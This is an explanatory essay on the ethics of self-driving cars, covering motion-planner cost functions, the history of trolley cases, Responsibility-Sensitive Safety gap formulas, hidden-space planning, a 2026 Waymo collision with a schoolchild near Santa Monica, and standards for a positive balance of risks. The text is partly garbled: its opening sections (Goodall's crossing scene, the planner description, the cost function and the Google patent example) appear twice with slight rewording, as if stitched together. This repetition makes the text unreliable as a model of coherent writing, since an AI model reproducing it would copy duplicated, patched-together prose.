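# Self-driving car ethics: preventing emergencies, minimising harm and staying neutral between people

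## What moral choices are built into a self-driving car

Self-driving car ethics is the part of applied ethics that deals with how cars without human drivers should distribute risk among the people on the road. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions. Its developers (the company and the engineers who design, train, test and update it) decide long before any trip how much room the car leaves a cyclist, how hard it brakes, and what it does when it can no longer avoid a crash. Legal scholars took up the subject first. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, dates the first papers in philosophy and ethics journals to 2014.

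Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, imagines an automated car that has stopped at a crossing while a pedestrian walks across. A distracted driver comes up behind it at 30 miles an hour. The automated car can detect the danger in time to pull into the neighbouring lane, which is free. If it does, its passengers escape unhurt, but the other car may carry on through the crossing. Even a driver who starts braking needs about 40 feet to stop from that speed on a dry road. If the automated car stays put, it absorbs much of the impact. Its passengers risk whiplash or worse, and the pedestrian probably walks away.

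Unlike a human driver, who might never look in the mirror, an automated driving system has sensors facing every direction. Its software will therefore determine who bears the risk, whether or not anyone meant to write a rule for that.

### How the software picks a path

Driving software runs in a loop, many times a second. It first uses data from cameras, radar and laser rangefinders to work out what is nearby, where it is and how fast it is moving. It then predicts where each road user may go next, giving each possibility a probability. Then a part of the software called the motion planner compares possible paths and speeds for the car and picks one. The car follows the chosen path for a moment before the loop starts again.

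*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a research planner with open code that shows the last stage, choosing a path, in detail. The planner generates many candidate paths from the car's current position. For each path, it calculates the expected harm to each road user: the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk. This rules out a tight overtake of a cyclist when the car could stay behind. The maximum cannot be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. The planner scores the paths in the best available level and executes the one with the lowest score.

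The formula that does the scoring is the cost function. In this planner it has three parts:

total cost = cost of risk + cost of lost mobility + cost of discomfort

Mobility means reaching the destination quickly, and discomfort comes from sharp acceleration and jerks. The developers choose how much weight to give risk, mobility and comfort. If no valid path remains, perhaps because every option exceeds the maximum risk, the planner ignores mobility and comfort and scores paths on risk alone.

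Any cost function that adds injury and delay together implies some exchange rate between them, even if nobody writes it down. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, a Google patent (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), describes a car stuck behind a truck that hides a traffic light. The car's software must decide whether to change lanes for a better view. The patent gives each bad event a magnitude: 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian, 20,000 for a crash with an oncoming vehicle and 5,000 for a crash with the truck. The software multiplies each magnitude by the event's probability. A 0.001% chance of hitting a pedestrian adds a penalty of 1, which is less than the 3 for a more likely crash from behind. Spoiling a planned right turn has a magnitude of 50, so hitting one pedestrian counts as much as spoiling 2,000 turns. These figures illustrate a method and are not evidence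 of what any car on the road uses.

The same arithmetic applies to the opening scene, here with invented numbers. Suppose that staying put carries a 90% chance of a crash from behind, with harm of 0.1 to the passengers, and that pulling away carries a 30% chance that the other car hits the pedestrian, with harm of 0.8. The expected harm is 0.09 for staying and 0.24 for leaving. A cost function that adds up everyone's risk keeps the car where it is, while one that counts only the passengers' risk moves it into the next lane.

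Developers could also get that second result without meaning to. Geisslinger and colleagues calculate the probability of collisions with the automated car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and explicitly leaves out collisions between other road users. A planner of either kind would calculate no risk to the pedestrian from pulling away, because the automated car would never touch her. Developers would have limited the calculation presumably for technical reasons, without anyone deciding that passengers matter more.

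Tolksdorf and colleagues also measured how much changing the risk term can shift danger between people. They simulated 683 scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway, using three versions of the term: risk from the automated car's perspective (which they call "egoistic"), risk from the perspective of the other road users, and the average of the two. In one left turn at a T-junction, the car went first under the egoistic version but stopped to let another vehicle pass under the other two. Across the scenarios, switching from the egoistic version to the average raised the automated car's risk by about 7.5 to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. I would not apply these percentages to real streets.

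## What moral choices are built into a self-driving car

Self-driving car ethics is the part of applied ethics concerned with how cars without human drivers should distribute risk among the people on the road. It focuses on the automated driving system, which is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within set conditions. Its developers (the company and the engineers who design, train, test and update it) decide long before any trip how much room the car leaves a cyclist, how hard it brakes, and what it does when it can no longer avoid a crash. Legal scholars took up the subject first. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, dates the first papers in philosophy and ethics journals to 2014.

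*Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) describes an automated car that has stopped at a crossing while a pedestrian walks across. A distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 miles an hour. The automated car can detect the danger and move into the free neighbouring lane in time. If it does, its passengers escape unhurt, but the other car may carry on through the crossing and hit the pedestrian. Even after the driver starts braking, that car needs about 40 feet to stop from that speed on a dry road. If the automated car stays put, it absorbs much of the impact, so its passengers risk whiplash or worse, but the pedestrian may well escape.

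A human driver might never look in the mirror, but an automated driving system has sensors facing every direction. Its software will therefore determine who bears the risk, whether or not anyone intended to write a rule for it.

### How the software picks a path

Driving software runs in a loop, many times a second. It first uses cameras, radar and laser rangefinders to identify what is nearby, where it is and how fast it is moving. It then predicts where each road user may go next, assigning a probability to each possibility. A part of the software called the motion planner then compares possible paths and speeds and picks one. The car follows that path for a moment before the loop starts again.

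*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes an open-source research planner that shows the last stage in detail. The planner generates many paths the car could take. For each path, it calculates the expected harm to each road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk, so it rules out a tight overtake of a cyclist when the car could stay behind. The maximum cannot be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. Finally, the planner scores the paths in the best available level and executes the one with the lowest score.

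The formula that does the scoring is the cost function. In this planner it normally has three parts:

total cost = cost of risk + cost of lost mobility + cost of discomfort

Mobility means reaching the destination quickly, and discomfort comes from sharp acceleration and jerks. The developers choose how much weight each part gets. If no valid path remains, perhaps because every option exceeds the maximum risk, the planner ignores mobility and comfort and scores paths on risk alone.

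*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), a Google patent, describes how a car stuck behind a truck that hides a traffic light could decide whether to change lanes for a better view. Each bad event has a magnitude: 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian, 20,000 for a crash with an oncoming vehicle, and 5,000 for a crash with the truck. The software multiplies each magnitude by the event's probability. A 0.001% chance of hitting a pedestrian therefore adds a penalty of 1, less than the 3 for a likelier crash from behind. Spoiling a planned right turn has a magnitude of 50, so hitting one pedestrian counts as much as spoiling 2,000 turns. These figures illustrate the method and are not evidence of what any car on the road uses. Still, any cost function that adds injury and delay together implies how much delay counts as much as a given injury,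 even if nobody writes that down.

The same arithmetic works for the opening scene, with invented numbers. Suppose that staying put means a 90% chance of a crash from behind, with harm of 0.1 to the passengers, and that moving into the next lane means a 30% chance that the other car hits the pedestrian, with harm of 0.8. The expected harm is 0.09 for staying and 0.24 for moving. A cost function that adds up everyone's risk therefore keeps the car where it is, while one that counts only the passengers' risk moves it into the next lane.

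Developers could also get that second result without meaning to. Geisslinger and colleagues calculate the probability of collisions with their own car. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, do the same and state that they leave out collisions between other road users. Either kind of planner would register no risk to the pedestrian from pulling away, because the automated car itself would not hit her. The planner would then favour the passengers without anyone having decided that they matter more, because developers had left some collisions out of the calculation, presumably for technical reasons.

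Tolksdorf and colleagues also measured how much changing the risk term can shift danger between people. They simulated 683 scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway with three versions of the term. The "egoistic" version used risk from the automated car's perspective, the second used risk from the perspective of other road users, and the third averaged the two. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic car went first, while under the other two versions it stopped to let another vehicle pass. Across the scenarios, switching from the egoistic version to the average raised the automated car's risk by about 7.5 to 8.7% and cut the risk to other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. These percentages may not carry over to real streets, because the simulated vehicles did not react to the automated car and the researchers set by hand how well others could predict its movements.

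Trade-offs of this kind existed before automation. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2012) gave the example of antilock brakes without electronic stability control, which lower the risk of death for people outside the car but may raise it for those inside.

### Why a choice made in an office is different

Human drivers also determine who gets hurt, but in a fraction of a second and mostly without deliberating. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, observes that society has had to accept the results more or less as fate. A developer has time, colleagues and crash statistics, and cannot use panic as an excuse. The developer's choice also applies in every car that runs the software. Kirchmair argues that over millions of cars and kilometres, even very unusual situations are likely to occur somewhere.

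A self-driving car cannot avoid these choices by handing control back to a person. Goodall cites simulator studies in which people riding in an automated car had seven seconds' warning of a stopped vehicle ahead, but still swerved and braked too hard and failed to check their blind spots. No software can predict with certainty what everyone on the street will do six seconds from now, so the warning will often come too late. Nyholm concludes that developers have to program the response in advance. When each of the car's options puts different people at risk, deciding how to program it is an ethical choice.

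This is also why the level of automation matters. SAE International, an engineers' association that sets technical standards, defines six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives with varying degrees of help from the car. At Level 3, the system drives but a human must be ready to take over. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready as long as the car stays within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may drive. Level 5 has no such limits. The ethical questions here concern cars with no responsible driver on board, which in practice means Level 4 and above.

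Developers can build in a moral choice without writing an explicit formula. Goodall describes a machine-learning system that generalises from people's scores of the morality of many sample responses. Such a system can respond to situations that nobody listed, but its developers may be unable to trace how it reached a particular response. Outsiders will also have trouble identifying the moral choice, because it depends on many examples and the judgments of the people who scored them.

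### What the trolley cases were for

Popular discussion of self-driving cars usually starts from a dilemma in which every available manoeuvre harms someone and the car's behaviour determines who is harmed. This dilemma is modelled on the trolley problem, which has a longer history than most people who cite it realise.

In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler described a motorist who can no longer stop but can still steer. There are people straight ahead, to the left and to the right, so someone will die whichever way the car goes. Kohler asked whether the law could punish the driver for a death caused by turning the wheel, and answered "certainly not". In 1951 the German criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a runaway freight car heading for a standing passenger train. A railway official diverts it into a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel held that the official was not culpable.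 Both men were asking whether to punish a person after the event, and excusing someone who acted in an emergency is different from recommending the act as a general rule.

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) tested the doctrine that a person may sometimes bring about a harm they merely foresee, even when they may not aim at the same harm. She compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can steer only onto a track with five workmen or a track with one. In the second, a judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. Both exchange one life for five, yet most people accept steering towards the one workman and are appalled by the execution. Foot came to think that the doctrine was the wrong explanation for this difference. The driver has negative duties not to injure the five and not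 to injure the one, and so should do the least injury possible. The judge would have to break a negative duty to fulfil a positive duty to bring aid, and duties of aid are generally weaker.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replied by replacing the driver with a bystander who sees the trolley heading for the five and can throw a switch. Throwing the switch would kill the one, whereas doing nothing would let the five die without the bystander killing them. Thomson thought it clear that the bystander may throw the switch, which would mean that killing one is not always worse than letting five die. Yet a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Thomson used the name "The Trolley Problem" for the puzzle of why the bystander may act when the surgeon may not. Kamm (2024) recalls that Thomson had first used it for the contrast between the surgeon and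 Foot's driver.

The lawyers and philosophers started from verdicts about the cases and tried to explain them. Neither group was asking how to program a machine. Kirchmair thinks that even the German Ethics Commission, whose 2017 report shaped German law on automated driving, conflated the two debates. Later surveys such as the Moral Machine instead used the cases to find out what people want cars to do.

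Nyholm adds three reasons for caution about the trolley cases. They leave out nearly everything except the number of people at risk, they set legal and moral responsibility aside, and they assume that everyone knows what will happen. Developers have to write software for situations they cannot foresee, with outcomes they can only estimate. Foot recognised this last difficulty herself, writing that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold and cling on as the tram went by. She set the uncertainty aside because her question did not depend on it, but it is most of the problem for a motion planner. The cases still have a more limited use, which Goodall defends in later work that Nyholm discusses. Developers can use them to stress-test a proposed rule before it is used on the road.

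One case of this kind does concern programming. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar imagines an automated car approaching a tunnel on a single-lane mountain road. A child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar asks how the car should react and, more pointedly, who should decide. In Queen's University's *The ethics of driverless cars*, he says that the case "focuses our attention on a design question". He argues that the passenger should decide, just as doctors leave end-of-life decisions to the patient, and that a designer who imposes an answer is being paternalistic.

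The analogy is imperfect because a patient who refuses treatment puts only himself at risk, while the passenger would also be choosing for the child. Letting the passenger decide also wouldn't remove the need to decide early. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* points out that an override may be useless because there may be no time to react.

### Three principles, one crossing

Three competing principles could guide developers. Under the prevention principle, they should keep emergencies from arising rather than decide how to resolve them. Under the harm-avoidance principle, avoiding or reducing injury and death takes priority over the car's other aims. Under the neutrality principle, the system must not favour some people at risk over others.

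If the crossing in Goodall's scene is empty, all three principles support pulling into the free lane, which prevents the crash, hurts nobody and favours nobody. If the pedestrian is there, the principles lead to different choices. Prevention applies to the seconds and minutes before the emergency. Developers might have the car brake early and gently, so that drivers behind have longer to react. That will help with many drivers but may do nothing about one who is not looking at the road. Once that driver is too close to stop, the car will still do something, but the prevention principle doesn't cover what that should be.

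Under harm avoidance, the car should stay where it is as long as the expected harm to its passengers is lower than the expected harm to the pedestrian. Goodall points out that a system that only compared harms would stay even if the impact left a passenger quadriplegic, since the pedestrian's death would be worse. He expects most people to find that unacceptable, not least because the passengers did nothing to cause the danger. This objection does not apply if the car is empty.

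Neutrality rules out pulling away just because the people inside are the customers. What else it requires depends largely on what counts as favouring someone. If favouring means giving one person's risk more weight than another's, a neutral system weights everyone equally and, with the invented numbers above, stays where it is. If it means selecting who comes to harm at all, the answer can depend on the car's position. In a variation of Goodall's scenario, the automated car starts in the neighbouring lane and could move across to shield the pedestrian. A system that compares harms would favour moving, while one that must never select a victim would keep to its lane. US common law would not require more of a human driver, since it generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger.

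Minimising harm and staying neutral between people can also conflict over what information the software may use. An impact would probably injure an eighty-year-old passenger more severely than a younger one, so a developer who wanted the most accurate estimate of harm would include age. But the neutrality principle forbids the system from ranking people by personal characteristics, including age. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left age and gender out of their harm model and accepted a less accurate estimate.

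## How a car can be designed to avoid emergencies

Harm avoidance and neutrality conflict only once somebody is in danger. Under the prevention principle, developers focus on keeping the car out of such situations, as rule 5 of the German Ethics Commission's 2017 report also recommends. This engineering concerns where the car drives, how fast it goes, how much room it leaves, and what happens when a part breaks.

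### Where the car may drive

Developers make the broadest preventive choice before the car sets off, when they define its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. If they have no good evidence that the software can drive safely in snow or on unlit country roads, they can exclude those conditions and avoid the emergencies that driving in them might cause.

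Fixed boundaries are easy to enforce because the route planner can use a map that contains only roads inside them. Limits that depend on temporary conditions, such as fog or a lane closure, are harder to enforce because the software may fail to detect those conditions. In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled up to 3,871 driving systems because the software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone, according to a recall letter from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator.

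The domain can also change with the time of day. A street outside a school is far more dangerous at 8:30 a.m. than at 11 a.m., and developers could keep their cars off it while parents drop off children. Families would then lose the service when they most want it, and the cars would use neighbouring streets, where there may also be children.

### Speed and sight

Inside the domain, speed matters most. A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed.

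Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car that takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s². At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car travels about 4.2 m before it starts braking and needs roughly another 12 m to stop, 16.2 m in all, so it hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. At 40 km/h, it stops in about 11 m, with 4 m to spare. Only the speed differs between the two cases, so whoever decided that 50 km/h was suitable for that street determined, before the pedestrian stepped out, that the car would hit them.

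The dividing line in this example is just under 48 km/h, but it changes a lot if the road is slippery. The table shows the same calculation with braking half as strong.

| Speed | Braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 km/h | 8 m/s² | 16.2 m | 16 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 8 m/s² | 11.0 m | stops in time |
| 50 km/h | 4 m/s² | 28.3 m | 37 km/h |
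| 40 km/h | 4 m/s² | 18.8 m | 20 km/h |

A carefully designed car keeps its stopping distance shorter than the stretch of road its sensors show to be clear, and recalculates that distance when grip or visibility changes. This is enough to avoid hitting a fallen tree, but not moving people and vehicles, because they can shorten the clear stretch faster than the car slows down.

### Following distance

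For the gap to the vehicle in front, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived a formula that many later safety models discuss. It belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. The rules are meant to turn the legal duty to take "reasonable care" into mathematics. In slightly simplified notation, the smallest safe gap is:

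d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

- d is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car (zero if the formula gives a negative number).
- v is the speed of the rear car, and u is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that response time.
- b is the weakest braking that the rear car will apply afterwards.
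- B is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, pessimistically assuming that it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance. The last is the distance the front car covers while braking to a stop, which the rear car can also use.

In this illustrative example, two cars are travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m and speeds up to 21 m/s before braking, then needs another 44.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe gap is 10.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 m, or about 1.5 seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

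If the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Since d allows for the worst case from that moment, the cars cannot touch, and the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked version of this proof, made with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

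The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than B, and the rear car cannot detect how hard the car ahead is able to brake. Developers could reduce this risk by raising B. At 10 m/s², the gap in the example grows to 34.35 m. If B is infinite, meaning that the car ahead could stop instantly, the gap becomes 54.35 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that regulators should set these values, since they determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others.

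### What a car may expect of other people

RSS has five rules in plain language. A car should not hit anyone from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as something others give, and should take care where visibility is limited. If it can avoid a crash without causing another, it must. Each rule depends on a judgment about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates parts of RSS into a formal logic of obligation and permission, calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally *social*" because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

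On a typical residential street, RSS gives pedestrians priority. If someone is standing in the road, the car must be able to stop outside a circle around them. The circle's radius is 50 cm if the pedestrian has a response time of half a second and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s². On a fast road with a pavement, the car has priority and does not have to slow down in case someone runs out. It must still brake if someone steps into the road at a safe distance, but under RSS it is not responsible if it hits someone who steps out any closer.

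Being free of responsibility for a crash is a weaker aim than preventing it, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge. They aim for a car that never causes a crash and compensates for reasonable mistakes by others. They also prove that no crashes would happen if everyone followed the rules, but children and distracted drivers don't always follow them.

Goodall's scene from the previous section, where a distracted driver approaches a stopped automated car from behind, illustrates the difference. The last RSS rule seems to require the automated car to pull into the free lane. If a pedestrian is on the crossing, the plain-language version might forbid this, because pulling away exposes her to the approaching car. The formal version only requires the automated car to avoid the approaching car and meet its own obligations to everyone else, so a collision between the approaching car and the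 pedestrian would not count against the move.

### Hidden spaces

A self-driving car has to allow for road users it cannot see, such as a child behind a parked van. If it assumed the worst everywhere, it could never turn out of a side road with a building on the corner, because a fast enough vehicle might always be coming. RSS therefore has the car assume that hidden road users may be moving at any speed up to a reasonable limit. In one of its examples, the car may assume that a child behind a parked car will not dart out. This limit can vary by place, so a regulator or developer could require more caution beside a school without abandoning the method.

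Recent research tries to keep cars from either ignoring hidden areas or becoming too cautious to move. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) presents a safety filter, a layer of software that corrects the planner's commands when they would lead into danger. The researchers recreated a blind crossing with two small wheeled robots and a wall. With a controller that ignored the hidden space, the robot reacted too late and collided. With the new filter, it steered away from the hidden area before detecting anything, and reached its goal. The proof behind the filter covers only the hidden movements included in its prediction, and the staged crossing with two slow robots was much simpler than a real street.

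Caution near hidden spaces can also be selective. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a planner that tracks every position a hidden road user could have reached. When the sensors see that part of this area is empty, the planner can rule out some possibilities. It also considers what the car will soon be able to see, and prepares both for somebody appearing and for nobody appearing. The car then doesn't have to brake early for a person it would still see in time. In a difficult simulated scene, the method guaranteed collision avoidance and was less conservative than planning without those future observations.

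### Standards for reasonable assumptions

If each company decided for itself how a pedestrian could reasonably be expected to behave, outsiders couldn't tell how cautious its cars were. IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineers' association IEEE published in April 2022, addresses this by listing the assumptions about other road users that developers must at least consider in their safety models. In slides on the draft, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

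A developer starts from one of several basic scenarios, such as following another vehicle, passing a cyclist, or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each kind of road user, the standard lists the quantities that need a limit. For a crossing pedestrian, these are speed, response time, and how quickly they can change direction. The developer builds the limits into a model like RSS. One option in the slides is a separate monitor that checks every path from the planner against the limits. Testers can also use the limits to decide which simulated cases to run.

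The slides give the limits as symbols, and most of the ethics lies in choosing the numbers. A companion review of 30 technical documents found pedestrian speeds ranging from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk to a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing away from one. It also found one running figure of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. Suppose a car passes a parked van with 1 m of clearance. Someone who emerges from behind the van at 1.5 m/s enters the car's path after about 0.67 seconds. At 4.6 m/s, it takes about 0.22 seconds, which is less than the 0.3 seconds the system needed to react in the earlier example, so braking can't help. The car would have to pass more slowly or leave more room. If the developer assumes that pedestrians only walk, the journey is quicker, but people who run are at greater risk.

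Regulators had set very few of these numbers by January 2022. IEEE found two precedents. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classifies braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and German rules let developers assume that vehicles ahead will not brake harder than 10 m/s². This assumed limit is B in the formula.

IEEE 3321-2024 later addressed this gap with methods for choosing and validating values, and for updating them as a traffic situation develops. An amendment to the original standard, IEEE 2846a-2025, followed. According to IEEE's working group page, neither the standard nor its amendment covers errors in perception or prediction, and compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car that makes reasonable assumptions about cyclists could therefore still hit one that its sensors missed.

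### When something fails

Engineers use redundancy to deal with such misses and with broken parts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object. If each made a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours of driving, and the errors were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, which is roughly the level of safety they aim for. The weak point is the assumption of independence. Heavy rain can degrade cameras and laser rangefinders at the same time, and two detectors trained on similar data may miss the same unusual object.

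In an ordinary car, a driver can press the pedal harder or pull the handbrake when the electronics fail. A car with nobody on board needs a second way to brake and a second way to power the brakes. If the backup is weaker than the main brakes, the car must also leave a longer gap while using it. In the earlier example, if the backup reduces b from 5 to 3 m/s², the safe gap doubles to about 59 m.

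The car should then stop somewhere safe, and at Level 4 the system must do this itself. Choosing the place can be difficult. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates an emergency for everyone behind it, and even on a slow city street a stopped car can block traffic.

Moving a car to a safer place can do more harm than leaving it where it stopped. IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, describes a Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, probably adding to the injuries. The Cruise car had stopped after the impact and was then trying to pull over. A safe stop therefore depends on the software correctly detecting what has just happened, which is hardest after a crash.

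### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked towards its front, and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The car braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb. Her injuries were minor, and she did not need to be taken away by ambulance. The car stopped almost at once and stayed in its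 lane until a remote assistant, who had called the emergency services, directed it to the kerb.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked hard from about 17 mph and hit the girl at under 6 mph. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If the model is right, the car's quick reaction spared the girl a much harder impact. The Robot Report notes that outsiders can't easily check the comparison because Waymo has not released video.

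Critics mostly object to the comparison itself. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, points out in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's model begins when the child becomes visible. It therefore measures how well a driver reacts, but not whether the driver should already have slowed down because children were getting out of cars all along the street. He adds that Waymo should arguably have kept its cars away from schools altogether. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he observes that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

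A rough calculation partly supports him. Over a given distance, steady braking takes the same amount off the square of the speed, whatever the starting speed. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes off 289 − 36 = 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so a car at 15 mph with the same brakes would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had detected her at the same distance. But this is hindsight, and had she appeared a metre closer, a car at 15 mph would probably have hit her too, at 5 or 6 mph. The Waymo car was also already well below the posted limit of 25 mph.

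A stretch of road with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the point of impact. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers from this that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. The NTSB does not say so, and the inference is shaky. With the reaction time and braking from the earlier example, the car would have travelled about 7 m beyond that stretch before the girl appeared. It could have sped up from 15 to 17 mph in that distance with gentle acceleration of about 1 m/s².

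Investigators have published few findings so far. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an inquiry on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. It describes a crossing guard, several double-parked vehicles and the girl running from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference affects how much warning the scene gave. NHTSA later asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB's report of 3 March gives no speed at impact and no probable cause.

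Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), records that the car was within its operational design domain, meaning that the limits on where and when it could drive allowed it on this street at this hour. Whatever the investigators conclude about the braking, allowing the car to drive there was a separate decision, made well before the girl opened the car door.

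### What caution costs

Some ways of preventing emergencies have only small drawbacks. Driving along a 500 m street at 40 km/h instead of 50 takes nine seconds longer. Slowing down seems an easy choice on a street full of parked cars and children, though the passengers lose that time on every trip and the pedestrians get nearly all of the benefit.

Longer gaps cause more problems on busy roads. With the gap of 29.35 m from the RSS example and cars 5 m long, one lane carries about 2,100 cars an hour at 72 km/h. If every car left enough room in case the one ahead stopped instantly, the lane would carry only about 1,200. Human drivers would also move into the longer gaps, and the automated car would have to fall back each time. If such cars became slow enough, some passengers might go back to driving themselves, which could cancel part of the safety gain.

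Needless braking is more dangerous than slow driving. A system that brakes hard for every shape that might be a child will often brake for a plastic bag. Suppose it does so at 50 km/h, slowing at 8 m/s², with a human driver 10 m behind. If that driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the second car hits the first at roughly 32 km/h. Had the automated car braked at 3 m/s², the driver behind could have stopped in time. Under RSS, the following driver would be at fault for driving too close, but people could still be injured. RSS also forbids cars to brake harder than a limit, B, because the cars behind rely on it. A low B therefore allows denser traffic but restricts how hard a car may brake for a real child.

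Predicting danger well before the last second lets a car brake early and gently, which avoids much of this conflict, but not all of it. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others ahead, behind and on both sides, cannot keep itself safe if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that this situation will arise on any motorway with more than two lanes, and that forbidding cars to enter it "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

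## What developers owe before and after release

Self-driving cars will eventually be in crashes, however carefully developers design them. Before release, developers therefore need evidence that the cars are safe enough for the people who will share the road with them. After release, they have to keep checking how the cars drive. When they find a fault, they have to repair it or keep the cars away from places where it is dangerous.

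### A positive balance of risks

The best-known standard for how safe self-driving cars must be comes from the German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Under rule 2, authorities should license automated driving only if it "promises to produce at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The Commission calls this a positive balance of risks. Under rule 3, risks that engineers cannot remove are acceptable as long as the balance is positive.

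But the balance is an average, so automated cars can pass even if they make one group less safe. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers injure 300 people in cars, 40 pedestrians and 20 cyclists, while automated cars injure 100, 20 and 30. The automated cars pass because total injuries fall from 360 to 150, but injuries to cyclists rise by half.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an expert report to the European Commission, proposes a test for self-driving cars. Under Recommendation 1, they should not increase total physical harm, and no category of road user should be at greater risk than under human driving. Under this standard, developers may not offset extra injuries with cleaner air or less congestion, and they have to meet it with every new model and update.

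That last condition matters because a long good record can hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet has had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles, and an update then raises its injury-crash rate to twice theirs. After another five million miles, it would still have had 77% fewer injury crashes overall.

Recommendation 1 is hard to apply strictly because almost any change in how a car drives will slightly raise the risk for somebody, perhaps wheelchair users or people on electric scooters. A literal reading could block an update that spares a hundred pedestrians because it injures one more motorcyclist. Grouping road users into broader categories makes this less likely, but it can hide added harm to particular groups, just as the overall average does.

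### Evidence before release

A new system has no crash record, so the authorities who license it have to judge a prediction of how safe it will be. Developers support that prediction with simulations, track tests and supervised driving on public roads. They may combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

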